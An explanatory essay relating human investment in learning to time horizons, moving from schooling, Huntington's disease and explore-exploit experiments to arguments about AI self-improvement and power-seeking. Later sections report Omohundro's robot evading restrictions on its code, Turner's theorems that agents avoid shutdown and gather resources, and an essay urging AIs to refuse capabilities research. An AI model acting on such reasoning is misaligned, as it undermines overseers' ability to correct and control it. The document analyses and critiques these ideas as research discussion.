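| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per year | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Average years of work, allowing for early deaths | 35 | 40 |
| Lifetime hours | 105,000 | 84,000 |
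| Rise in pay needed to justify another year at school | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The later generation works 20% fewer hours, but a smaller rise in pay is enough to make another year at school worthwhile, because this generation works for five more years. The shorter working year makes no difference, because it reduces both the benefit of schooling and the pay that a student gives up, and the two effects cancel out.

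This example assumes that a year at school teaches as much as it used to. Hazan's model assumes that students study less when workers work fewer hours, in which case a school year would teach less and the objection would stand. But by Hazan's own figures, American pupils' attendance rose from about 80 days a year in 1870 to 150 in 1940, while the working year got shorter.

Hansen and Lønstrup (2011), in *Life expectancy and income*, also showed that people who expect to live longer may reasonably choose both more education and earlier retirement, so Hazan's test doesn't rule out an effect of longer lives on schooling. But the Huntington estimates suggest that this effect was small, at least for American colleges since 1960.

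### Why spending on health rises with age

People spend less on learning as they get older but more on their health, although Becker counted both as investments in human capital. Health spending rises partly because older people are ill more often and insurers or governments pay many of their bills. But a heart operation can also add years to a person's life, while a language course is useful only during the years they have left.

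The benefit of a treatment also depends on how close the danger is. Halving the risk of a fatal heart attack over the next ten years does little for a 30-year-old, whose risk is already tiny, but may add years to the life of a 70-year-old. Being closer to death can therefore make health care more valuable even as it makes new skills less valuable.

Huntington carriers are an exception because most health care can do little to lengthen their lives. Among people who had ever smoked, Oster and colleagues found that 62.5% of those who had tested positive for the mutation still smoked, compared with 34.5% of those who had tested negative. Quitting at 40 lowers the risk of an early death by 7.5 percentage points for someone who would otherwise live to 70, but by less than one point for someone who would otherwise die at 50.

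People whose symptoms began before the usual age for cancer screening were also 15 percentage points less likely ever to have been screened. The same researchers estimate that breast cancer screening adds about a year to the life of a woman without the Huntington mutation, but only about 11 days to that of a woman who already has symptoms at 35, because the disease would probably kill her before a cancer did.

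## Laboratory experiments that lengthen or shorten the horizon

A pension reform or a genetic test changes people's income, plans and mood as well as their horizon. In a laboratory, researchers can change the horizon and little else, for instance by giving someone six more turns in a game instead of one. The same person can play both versions, so differences in age, schooling or employer can't explain the results.

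Players in these games usually learn which of several options is best rather than acquiring a skill. They can take the option that looks best now or explore, which means choosing an option partly for what they can learn from it.

### When it pays to try something unknown

Suppose a player can choose between two slot machines. The player has a 0.6 chance of winning on the old machine. The chance of winning on the new machine is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the player's chance of winning on a first try is 0.5. Trying the new machine once therefore gives 0.1 fewer expected wins on that play than using the old one.

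The player also learns from that try. The new machine's expected chance rises to 2/3 after a win and falls to 1/3 after a loss. In general, it is (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w wins in n tries.

With three tries left, the old machine brings 3 × 0.6 = 1.80 wins. Starting with the new machine works out as follows:

- The first try brings 0.50 wins on average.
- If it loses, the player goes back to the old machine, and the other two tries bring 1.20.
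- If it wins, the player stays. The second try wins with a chance of 2/3. After another win the new machine's chance is 3/4, and after a loss it is 1/2, so the player switches to the old machine. The two tries bring 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.37.
- A first win and a first loss are equally likely, so the total is 0.50 + (½ × 1.20) + (½ × 1.37) = 1.78.

The old machine is slightly better. With four tries left, the old machine yields 2.40 wins on average. If the player starts with the new machine and loses, three tries on the old one yield 1.80. If the first try wins, the second has a 2/3 chance of winning. A second win leaves two tries worth 3/4 + (3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 1.50, while a loss leaves two tries on the old machine, worth 1.20. The three tries after a first win are therefore worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.50) + (1/3 × 1.20) = 2.07. Starting with the new machine yields a total of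 0.50 + (½ × 1.80) + (½ × 2.07) = 2.43, so it is now the better first choice.

The value of information is the number of extra wins a player can expect from making better choices later. If a player with four tries left wins the first, the expected wins from the remaining three rise from 1.80 to 2.07. The player wins that first try half the time, so the information is worth about 0.13 extra wins.

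| Tries left | Cost of trying the new machine | Value of the information | Old machine only | New machine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 3.60 | 3.74 |

As in Ben-Porath's model, what a player gives up to learn stays the same, while the value of learning falls as the horizon shrinks. Learning should also come early, as it does in the model. A player who is going to try the new machine should do so on the first turn, because each turn of delay leaves fewer tries in which to use the result.

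### People seek more information in longer games

In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) tested whether people invest less in learning when their remaining horizon is shorter. They designed a game called the "horizon task", which researchers have since adapted for AI models. In the study, 31 Princeton students each played 320 rounds. In each round, they chose between two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average that the students did not know.

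The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each round. In some rounds, the students had to play one machine once and the other three times, so they knew less about the first. They then had either one free choice or six, and the screen showed them how many. Wilson and colleagues compared the first free choice in short and long rounds, when the students had the same amount of information but different horizons.

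The dictated plays solve a problem with simpler games. People normally play the machine that seems better, so the one they know least about also looks worse. The experimenter then can't tell whether they avoid it because they don't want information or because they expect a low payout.

Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 valued information more in long rounds, when they had six choices left. In these rounds, they chose the less familiar machine half the time even when its average payout so far was 8 points lower. According to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025), an ideal player would give up 3 points for the information in a long round and none in a short one. The students were therefore right to value information more in long rounds, but they overvalued it.

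Their choices also became more erratic in long rounds. Wilson and colleagues call this random exploration, because someone who sometimes picks the worse-looking machine will occasionally find that it is better. Directed exploration, which means deliberately choosing the less familiar machine, more closely resembles investment in learning.

Both effects reappear in much larger samples. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled eight studies with 1,392 players, almost none of whom had taken part in the original experiment. The players sought more information in long rounds, and their choices were harder to predict. Neural networks that weren't given the players' identities correctly predicted 81% of first free choices in short rounds and 73% in long ones. This difference appeared in people's first round, so they didn't need practice to respond to the horizon.

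Luo and colleagues also found that choices became more predictable as a long round went on. This could reflect the shrinking horizon, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of first choices, because most people have worked out which machine is better after several plays and would settle on it even if the round had no end.

How much people deliberately explore is linked to how much they discount later rewards, as well as to the length of the round. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found this correlation using the horizon task. The discount rate also affects investment in learning in Ben-Porath's formula, but a correlation between individuals can have many causes.

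### Older players respond to the horizon too

In the horizon task, a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same number of choices left. If older people learn less only because they have fewer years left, they should explore as much as young people in the task.

*Differential Impacts of Healthy Cognitive Aging on Directed and Random Exploration* (Mizell, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 51 people aged 65 to 74 with 32 aged 18 to 25. The older players sought less information overall, and about a quarter of them avoided the less familiar machine even when it was clearly the better choice. Phelps and colleagues extended this sample to 157 older and 141 younger adults and found the same gap.

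Yet both age groups sought more information when the round was longer, and by similar amounts. The older players were also reluctant to seek information when only one choice remained and it was worthless to everyone, so something other than the length of the game must explain their reluctance.

Spreng and Turner (2021) attribute older people's preference for familiar options to accumulated knowledge, weaker cognitive control and a shift towards emotional goals. No one can know from experience which of two new slot machines pays more, but people who have long relied on what they know may still do so out of habit. They may have formed that habit because their real horizon is short, which would make the horizon an indirect cause.

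Exploring less did not hurt the older group's performance on average. They chose the better machine 76% of the time, compared with 75% for the younger group, partly because their choices were less erratic in long rounds. But the older players were not typical of their age, since they had about three more years of education than the younger players, and Phelps and colleagues had excluded a fifth of the older volunteers for low scores on a cognitive test.

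Teenagers respond less than young adults do when a game is made longer, PsyPost reports. People may have to develop the ability to plan for a long horizon, so those with the most time ahead may not be the best at taking it into account.

### Imagining more or less time to live

Psychologists have also tried to change how much time people feel they have left in life. Most of these experiments test Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory. *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999) divides people's social goals into acquiring knowledge and managing emotions. It argues that people put knowledge first when the future seems open-ended and emotional goals first when time seems short.

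The part about knowledge is close to Ben-Porath's argument, since knowledge takes time to bring benefits. The part about emotion goes beyond that argument by implying that people near an ending will want some things more than before, such as an evening with an old friend, because they get the benefit immediately.

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, asked people to choose whom to spend free time with: a close relative, a new acquaintance or a writer whose book they had read. Older people tended to choose the relative. When they imagined that a medical advance had given them 20 more healthy years, this preference disappeared. Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson had earlier found that younger people about to move away made choices like those of older people.

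A similar shift occurs when one option is explicitly a source of knowledge. In two later experiments, both younger and older adults who felt that time was limited were more likely to prefer people they were close to over people who were knowledgeable, unless they were mentally tired.

These results can't show that anyone valued information less. A woman who thinks she has six months to live may choose to see her sister rather than a novelist because she longs to see her, even if she is as curious about the novel as ever. The horizon task avoids this problem because neither slot machine has any emotional meaning.

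Experiments on novelty have the same difficulty. In *Ending on a familiar note*, Winet and O'Brien (2023) ran eight experiments with 5,889 people and found that those who felt an ending approach were more drawn to familiar activities. On the last night of a holiday, for example, people may return to their favourite restaurant because there is little point in discovering a new one, but they may also want to say goodbye. The experiments also found that people did not choose the familiar option simply because it was safer.

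People with shorter horizons still seek some kinds of information. Shavit and Carstensen (2020), in *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, offered 262 people aged 18 to 93 a choice between four activities and let them look up details first. Older people wanted more information, especially about how emotionally meaningful each activity would be. This is consistent with the economic model, because the information helped with a decision they were about to make, and people with less time left have more reason to choose well how they spend it.

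*Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams* reports an experiment in which 454 workers faced a choice closer to career decisions, between a familiar team and a new one. Age had no overall relationship with preferring the familiar team, because two effects cancelled out. Older workers saw less time ahead of them at work, and people who saw less time ahead were more likely to prefer the familiar team. But among people who saw the same amount of time ahead, older workers were less likely to prefer it. Joining a new team involves some learning, though people may also want or avoid it for social reasons.

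### Failed replications

Most tests of Carstensen's theory have little to do with learning. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that the most frequently examined emotional goal was a preference for positive things over negative ones.

In one such study in 2016, Sarah Barber and colleagues asked some people to write about their plans as if they had only six months left to live in good health, and others as if they would live to 120. Both groups then looked at pictures and described as many as they could remember. Those who had imagined six months remembered relatively more positive pictures, as older people often do.

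Stephenson (2025), in *Replication of Thinking about a limited future enhances the positivity*, repeated the experiment with 149 people and found no difference between the groups. A sample of that size had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. Stephenson did not have all the original instructions, and suggested that people who take online surveys may put less effort into such writing tasks than they used to.

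Mara Mather, one of Barber's co-authors, has since had trouble finding the effect too. *About time?* (Kennedy and Mather, 2026) used the same writing task in three experiments with 236, 431 and 259 younger adults. The participants watched pictures flash past at ten a second and had to spot one that was rotated. People usually miss the rotated picture when an emotional one comes just before it, and positive pictures distract older people more than younger people. Imagining a short life had little effect on which pictures distracted the participants. When Kennedy and Mather added a memory test, the results went in the opposite direction from Barber's.

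These failures concern attention to and memory for emotional pictures, so they don't count directly against the idea that a short horizon discourages learning. They do raise doubts about whether a few minutes of writing can change a 20-year-old's sense of how long life will last. In *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge the related problem that several questionnaire studies of people's sense of the future found no link between seeing less time ahead and preferring positive information.

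Questionnaires show a more consistent link with motivation. *Motivational power of future time perspective* (Andre, van Vianen and colleagues, 2018) combined 77 sets of results from 31,558 people and found small to medium relationships between people's outlook on the future and their attitudes and behaviour in education, work and health. But the questionnaires often measured how much people cared about the future as well as how they thought about it. A more relevant systematic review, *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, found that workers who saw their future as more open had a stronger desire to grow at work. That could be because a long horizon encourages learning, or because people who like to learn see more opportunities ahead.

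### From six choices to forty years

The horizon task gives the cleanest evidence that people want more information when they have longer to use it, but it can't show how large the effect is over a career. Six choices take well under a minute, so discounting hardly matters, and each additional choice noticeably raises the value of information. Such a short game can't test the model's prediction that a 35-year-old should learn nearly as much as a 25-year-old, because that prediction depends on discounting.

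Players also know exactly when each round will end, find out within seconds whether exploring was worthwhile, and can correct a mistake in the next round. A 50-year-old worker deciding whether to retrain doesn't know exactly when he will retire, and he makes the choice only once or twice. The Huntington studies suggest that people may also avoid thinking about having little time left to live, but players have no reason to avoid thinking about the end of a slot-machine game.

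Players give up a few points to learn in the game, while learning a trade takes months of effort and lost pay. What players learn becomes useless when the round ends, and it doesn't make them better at learning anything else. Phelps and colleagues paid people $20 an hour regardless of their score, so giving up points didn't reduce their earnings. If it had, people might have explored less or thought harder about whether exploring was worthwhile.

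It is also unclear whether people who explore more in these games learn more in everyday life. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, a study of three such games, found that people's tendency to explore carried over from one game to another but was unrelated to their answers to personality questionnaires.

A closer test of Ben-Porath's model would be to pay people per finished piece of work and let them practise a faster technique first. Some would then work for twenty minutes and others for several days. If the time left to benefit matters for skills as it does for slot machines, the twenty-minute group should practise less, even if both groups learn equally quickly and earn the same per piece.

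## The argument that almost any goal rewards self-improvement

Theorists asked whether AI agents would invest in their own abilities well before anyone could test it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, whatever their goals. Bostrom (2012) made a more qualified version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. If Omohundro's claim held without exception, an agent with an hour left would have as much reason to learn as one with a century left, and AI agents would not share the human tendency to invest less in learning as the horizon shrinks.

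Whether a goal rewards self-improvement depends largely on the agent's objective horizon, the span of time over which outcomes count towards its goal. This can differ from how long the agent runs. For example, a robot might plant trees for one afternoon, with the goal of having as many as possible alive in a hundred years. It can use a new planting technique only that afternoon, so a long objective horizon isn't enough to make learning worthwhile.

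### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro explained the argument in a 2008 conference talk, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. His main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Such a robot can change its own software or hardware. A good move helps it in one game, but a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning helps it in every later game. Omohundro described this as "better performance forever" and concluded that the robot would be strongly motivated to make such changes. If its designers denied it access to its own code, it would try to get around the restriction, perhaps by building another program to do the calculations it could not do itself.

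Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps people with many of their goals.

The argument relies heavily on the word "forever". If the robot cared only about the game in progress, a faster algorithm would help it only for the remaining moves, and rewriting its code would use up time on the clock. Omohundro's robot has no last game, so it is like the person in Ben-Porath's model who never retires, for whom a unit of skill keeps its full value. In the talk, Omohundro mentions the resources that improvement takes only in passing, when he says that a system will remove its irrationalities if this isn't too expensive.

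A change could also accidentally alter the robot's goals and make it work against its present ones from then on, so Omohundro expected systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything. This adds to the effort of improving, and an agent whose goal ends soon has little time for the benefits to outweigh that effort. Salib (2024) goes further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that most agents would decline to improve themselves because the improved version might not share their goals.

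### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals, known as convergent instrumental goals, because these would help with a wide range of final goals and in many situations. His list includes staying in existence, acquiring resources and cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning or more knowledge.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. His argument for cognitive enhancement, that better reasoning leads to better decisions, includes no such condition. But it needs one too, because an agent gains from better reasoning only if it still has decisions to make that affect its goal.

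Bostrom also limited the argument in other ways. Learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage and processing power, so an agent may prefer to know less. If it can get reliable expert advice, it may not need expertise of its own. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to fix those beliefs if it never bets. Information that will never change an agent's decisions is useless to it, just as a player with one try left gains nothing by learning about a new slot machine.

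Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that does better with less intelligence. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process information, and digests part of its own brain.

The sea squirt eats part of its brain once a complex brain is no longer worth its upkeep. It goes on living afterward, so its lifespan doesn't explain the change. It also gets something back from what it eats, whereas people can't get anything back by giving up a skill they no longer need. A software agent could, by deleting stored knowledge to free up memory.

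Bostrom argues that an agent has the strongest reason to seek cognitive enhancement when its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. Such an agent might be able to shape the whole future of life that began on Earth, so it would value self-improvement very highly. An agent whose goal ends in an hour would gain almost nothing from the same opportunity, because nearly all of that future would not count toward its goal. A limit on quantity would not have the same effect, since an agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep checking them indefinitely.

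### Discounting and deadlines

Bostrom made two remarks about discounting that seem to conflict. He said that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment in technology. He also argued that discounting would not make an agent stop expanding through space to collect resources. Discounting makes resources collected in the distant future worth almost nothing today, but he argued that it shrinks the present cost of a later expedition by the same proportion, so the expedition remains worthwhile.

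The same reasoning applies to cognition if the cost and benefit of an improvement stay the same over time. Suppose an upgrade, like the course for workers, costs 5,000 and adds 1,000 units of output a year, and the discount rate is 5%. The table shows present values.

| When the agent upgrades | Cost | Gain if the goal never ends | Gain if the goal ends 35 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5,000 | 20,000 | 16,374 |
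| In 30 years | 1,157 | 4,628 | 1,002 |

If the goal never ends, the gain is four times the cost whether the agent upgrades now or in 30 years. If the goal has an end date, the gain is more than three times the cost if the agent upgrades now, but less than the cost if it waits 30 years. The discount rate is the same in both cases, so only the end date explains the difference.

A high discount rate makes the upgrade a bad investment at every date. At 25% a year, the extra output is worth only 4,000 at the time of the upgrade, even if it continues forever, so the agent never gives up 5,000 for it. Bostrom's two remarks are therefore consistent. A constant discount rate, like a constant risk that a career will end, lowers investment from the start but doesn't make it fall over time.

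An impatient agent and an agent with a deadline may therefore behave alike at one moment and differently later. If researchers see an agent decline an upgrade, they can't tell which kind it is. To find out, they would have to offer it the same upgrade with different amounts of time left to pursue its goal.

### Theorems about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building, and receives a reward in each. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A higher γ makes the agent more far-sighted. A discount rate of 5% per step corresponds to a γ of about 0.95. When γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, and when γ is 1, the agent maximizes its average reward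 over an endless future.

In this model, power is how well the agent could do from its current state, averaged across many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent knows the rewards. If it has shut down, it stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 on average. If it can settle in either of two states, it picks the better one and gets 2/3 on average. If it can visit a second state but must return to the first after each visit, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

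| Agent's position | Power at γ = 0 | Power at γ = 0.5 | Power as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Can visit a second state but not stay | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Can settle in either state | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ability to stay in the second state is worth nothing to an agent that looks only one step ahead, and is worth more the further ahead an agent looks.

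Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything another action offers, and the agent can't reach those options any other way. If any goal's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is best for at least as many of the resulting goals as the other action is.

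This theorem holds at any discount factor, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the symmetry it requires. It also allows the two actions to tie. At a factor of 0, the agent considers only the next state, so the actions are equally likely to be best if every state's reward comes from the same distribution. For factors strictly between 0 and 1, the action with more useful options is best more often than the other in some sets of shuffled goals, and less often in none.

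Other theorems in the paper apply to many more environments, but only to agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. For most possible goals, these agents avoid states they can never leave, including shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore better for most possible goals, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

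Turner and colleagues conjecture from these results that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They limit this conjecture to agents with a discount factor close to 1.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) suggests that short-sighted agents may still tend to gather short-term power, and far-sighted agents long-term power. In a simple version of the model with a discount factor of 0, the most powerful next state is the one with the most immediate exits, even if all of them lead to dead ends. Similarly, an agent whose goal ends soon might take over extra processors for ten minutes but have no reason to design a better processor.

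None of these theorems deals directly with a goal that ends on a fixed date. A low discount factor describes an agent that is equally short-sighted at every step, so its incentives don't change as time passes. Researchers could add a clock to the model, but shuffling the rewards would then produce many goals that reward the agent for what happens after the deadline.

### How learning enters the model

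The main theorems assume that the agent already acts optimally, so it has nothing left to learn. Turner and colleagues drop this assumption in an appendix. What an agent can do also depends on what it knows. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone could in theory pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery.

In one example, an agent has five possible final states ahead of it, each two steps away. The agent has so many possible actions that it is extremely unlikely to find two of these states by chance. If the reward for each final state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 0.5. Its power rises to 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the final states, and to 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five.

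This shows that learning can increase power, which is the closest these results come to self-improvement. But the calculation assumes an endless future and leaves out the time the agent spends exploring. An agent that cared only about the next step would have a power of 0.67 once it knew how to reach each of the two states one step away. Finding the hidden final states would add nothing, because they are more than one step away.

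### Useful does not mean pursued

Critics of these arguments mostly discuss whether AI agents would seek power over humanity, but several of their objections also apply to self-improvement. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis claims both that certain things would help agents with many different goals and that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

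An agent may likewise benefit from better cognition and still not pursue it, for instance if that meant using computers its owner had reserved for something else. This objection is strongest when improvement would harm someone or break a rule, but it gives an agent little reason not to practise a skill on its own time. Thorstad mainly disputes the much stronger claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Agents could improve themselves without seeking nearly that much power.

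Thorstad also objects to counting possible goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of rearranging the values this person places on the four outcomes would make them a criminal, but that doesn't mean they came close to being one. Upbringing and moral learning made some values far more likely than others, and training may do the same for AI agents.

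Another example replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is the best choice for most goals. Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would see that its states are all much the same, counting states doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

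Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, so real goals are not a random sample. But they reply that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether it is also hard to avoid rewarding self-improvement depends partly on whether developers can give agents goals that end when the task ends.

### Abilities that cost nothing

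The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that some ways of defining power make its usefulness trivial. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes his remark that "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable". Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that predictions of dangerous power-seeking require more assumptions about what agents are like and what they want.

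Tarsney partly defends the original argument. In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more likely. An agent given free information can ignore it, so it keeps every option it had and may gain new ones. Tarsney treats cognitive improvements as a source of information because they let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has.

Tarsney answers the charge of triviality by arguing that an agent may also make sacrifices to gain power. If a new position would let an agent do better whatever its goals were, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would take at least a small risk to reach it. The theorem doesn't specify how large a risk. For skills, Ben-Porath's formula gives how much is worth giving up to gain them, and that amount depends on the horizon.

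Tarsney also proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two powers. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes should raise that outcome's chance to 25%, because ruling out another would raise it to only 11%.

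The same problem arises when learning takes time. An agent that spends half of its last hour studying may gain new abilities, but it can no longer do anything that takes longer than 30 minutes. Whether it should study therefore depends on its goals. If it has decades left, losing half an hour rules out very little, so learning is much closer to the free information in Tarsney's proof.

Tarsney expects the argument to predict behaviour better when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with nearly any goal. The argument may predict little when agents face many strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Bostrom's strongest case for cognitive enhancement also involved an agent that could gain a decisive advantage, so neither argument gives much reason to expect an agent with an ordinary task to be as eager to seek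 power or improve itself.

### Goals that end in an hour, in a year or never

Suppose an agent wants to produce as much as possible and can spend 30 minutes improving its methods. If only the next hour counts, the improvement must double the agent's speed to make up for the lost time. If the next year counts, a lasting speedup of about 0.006% is enough.

The agent with an hour left should therefore still make improvements that pay off within minutes, such as reading the manual before using an unfamiliar tool. It should also learn any skill it can't do the task without, because it gives up no output while learning. But it has no reason to start an improvement, such as a long course of training, that would be ready only after the hour was up.

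The agent with a year left most closely parallels a human career, because it makes large improvements early and fewer near the end. In its last hour, it faces the same choice as an agent that started with only an hour.

An agent whose goal never ends has no deadline to slow its learning, but it may run out of improvements worth making. If it cares only about its average output over an endless future, it can wait a century to improve itself without lowering that average. An agent that discounts later output does lose by waiting, like Becker's 18-year-old with $100 to invest.

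## Which assumptions of the human model hold for an AI agent

Suppose an agent has H hours for a task and wants to get as much work done as possible. It can first spend c hours on an improvement that raises its work rate by a fraction g. It then has H − c hours left and works at 1 + g times its old speed, so the improvement pays if (1 + g)(H − c) is greater than H. This is the same as

H > c(1 + g)/g

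A 25% speedup saves time overall only if the task would otherwise take more than five times as long as making the improvement. That threshold is ten hours for an improvement that takes two hours, and half an hour for one that takes six minutes. For a 1% speedup, the task must take more than 101 times as long as the improvement.

This rule simplifies Ben-Porath's to a single block of learning with no discounting or depreciation. A short task removes the incentive to improve only when the improvement is slow relative to the length of the task. Retraining as an electrician takes years, so a worker with four years left has a short horizon. An agent may need only a few minutes to write a script that automates a repetitive step, so an afternoon is a long horizon for that improvement.

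### Running time and objective horizon

H in the rule is the agent's running time or its objective horizon, whichever is shorter.

An agent might run for 30 days on a series of one-hour tasks and care only about the task in progress. It would never gain from the two-hour improvement within a single task, although the improvement would add about 178 hours' worth of work over the month. A person who does one-hour jobs all day would probably make the improvement, because people care about tomorrow's jobs too.

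An agent with little reason to improve its own abilities can still have a reason to improve other agents' abilities if it has a long-term objective. The tree-planting robot works for only one afternoon, but it could pass a new technique on to the robot that plants the next day.

An agent may also not know how long it will run. The online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that AI companies discard each model once they have a better one. If the risk of replacement is the same every month, the agent is like the worker whose industry might close at any time. The risk gives it less reason to invest in learning, but that reason doesn't weaken further as time passes.

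### Sharing an improvement among copies

Someone who has learned a trade can't simply hand over the skill, because every apprentice has to spend time learning it. Bostrom expects advanced software agents to be able to duplicate themselves exactly and download skills. If one of N copies spends c hours on an improvement and then shares it with the others at no cost, the break-even rule becomes

H > c × (1 + 1/(Ng))

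The table shows how long a task must be for a two-hour improvement to pay.

| Gain in speed | One agent | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202 hours | 4 hours |
| 5% | 42 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 25% | 10 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 100% | 4 hours | just over 2 hours |

Having many copies can make up for a short horizon, especially when the gain is small, but the task must still last longer than the improvement takes to make. Copies could also divide the improvement work. If 100 copies shared two hours of work perfectly, they would finish in just over a minute, and a 25% gain would more than make up for that time in any task longer than six minutes. But few improvements can be divided perfectly; each step of a training run, for instance, depends on the one before.

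The agent must also value what its copies produce. Salib argues that many agents won't, because developers usually have to reward an agent for its own results. Rewarding it whenever anyone made a paperclip would teach it very little. If an agent learns the goal of bending as much metal as possible itself, an exact copy will also want to bend the metal itself, and the two will compete for it. The one-agent column then applies no matter how many copies are running. But people often ask an agent for a result, such as a working program, without caring which copy produces it. An agent that adopted such a goal would value its copies' work.

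### Gains that outlast the task

A person's skills are lost when the person dies, but an agent's notes, tools and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can remain after a task ends. Suppose a coding agent could spend 20 minutes writing a tool that saves five minutes on the current task and on each of the next hundred. Writing the tool saves about eight hours overall if all of these tasks count towards the agent's goal, but wastes 15 minutes if only the current task counts.

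The developer would want the agent to write the tool in either case. Firms face a similar conflict with a worker who is about to leave, since they may benefit from the worker's notes long afterwards. A developer can resolve the conflict by assigning the agent the task of writing the tool.

Developers can do the same with the improvement of AI itself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), acting as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it did so without further help. When then asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, partly because the system had little computing power.

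An agent whose goal ends in an hour may spend the whole hour improving AI because someone asked it to, just as an employee may take training that the employer chose. Rapid progress in AI abilities therefore doesn't show that AI agents have long objective horizons.

### When one improvement makes the next cheaper

Ben-Porath's neutrality assumption may fail for an AI agent, because getting better at AI research might speed up the agent's own improvement far more than it speeds up its other work. Conitzer traces this idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines. AI researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

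Suppose an agent's first 25% speedup takes two hours to make, and each further 25% speedup takes half as long as the one before. In an eight-hour task, the first isn't worth making on its own, because the agent would get only 7.5 hours' worth of work done. But making four in a row takes 3.75 hours and leaves the agent 2.4 times as fast, so it gets 10.4 hours' worth done. Making all four lets the agent get more done in any task longer than about 6.4 hours, while making only the first helps only in tasks longer than ten hours.

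An agent with a fairly short deadline may therefore have reason to start improving, if it can complete enough of the series in time. The pattern can't continue forever, because that would fit an unlimited number of speedups into four hours. Improvements may also get harder as the easy ones run out, and Conitzer accepts that recursive self-improvement might fizzle out.

### Improvement comes early

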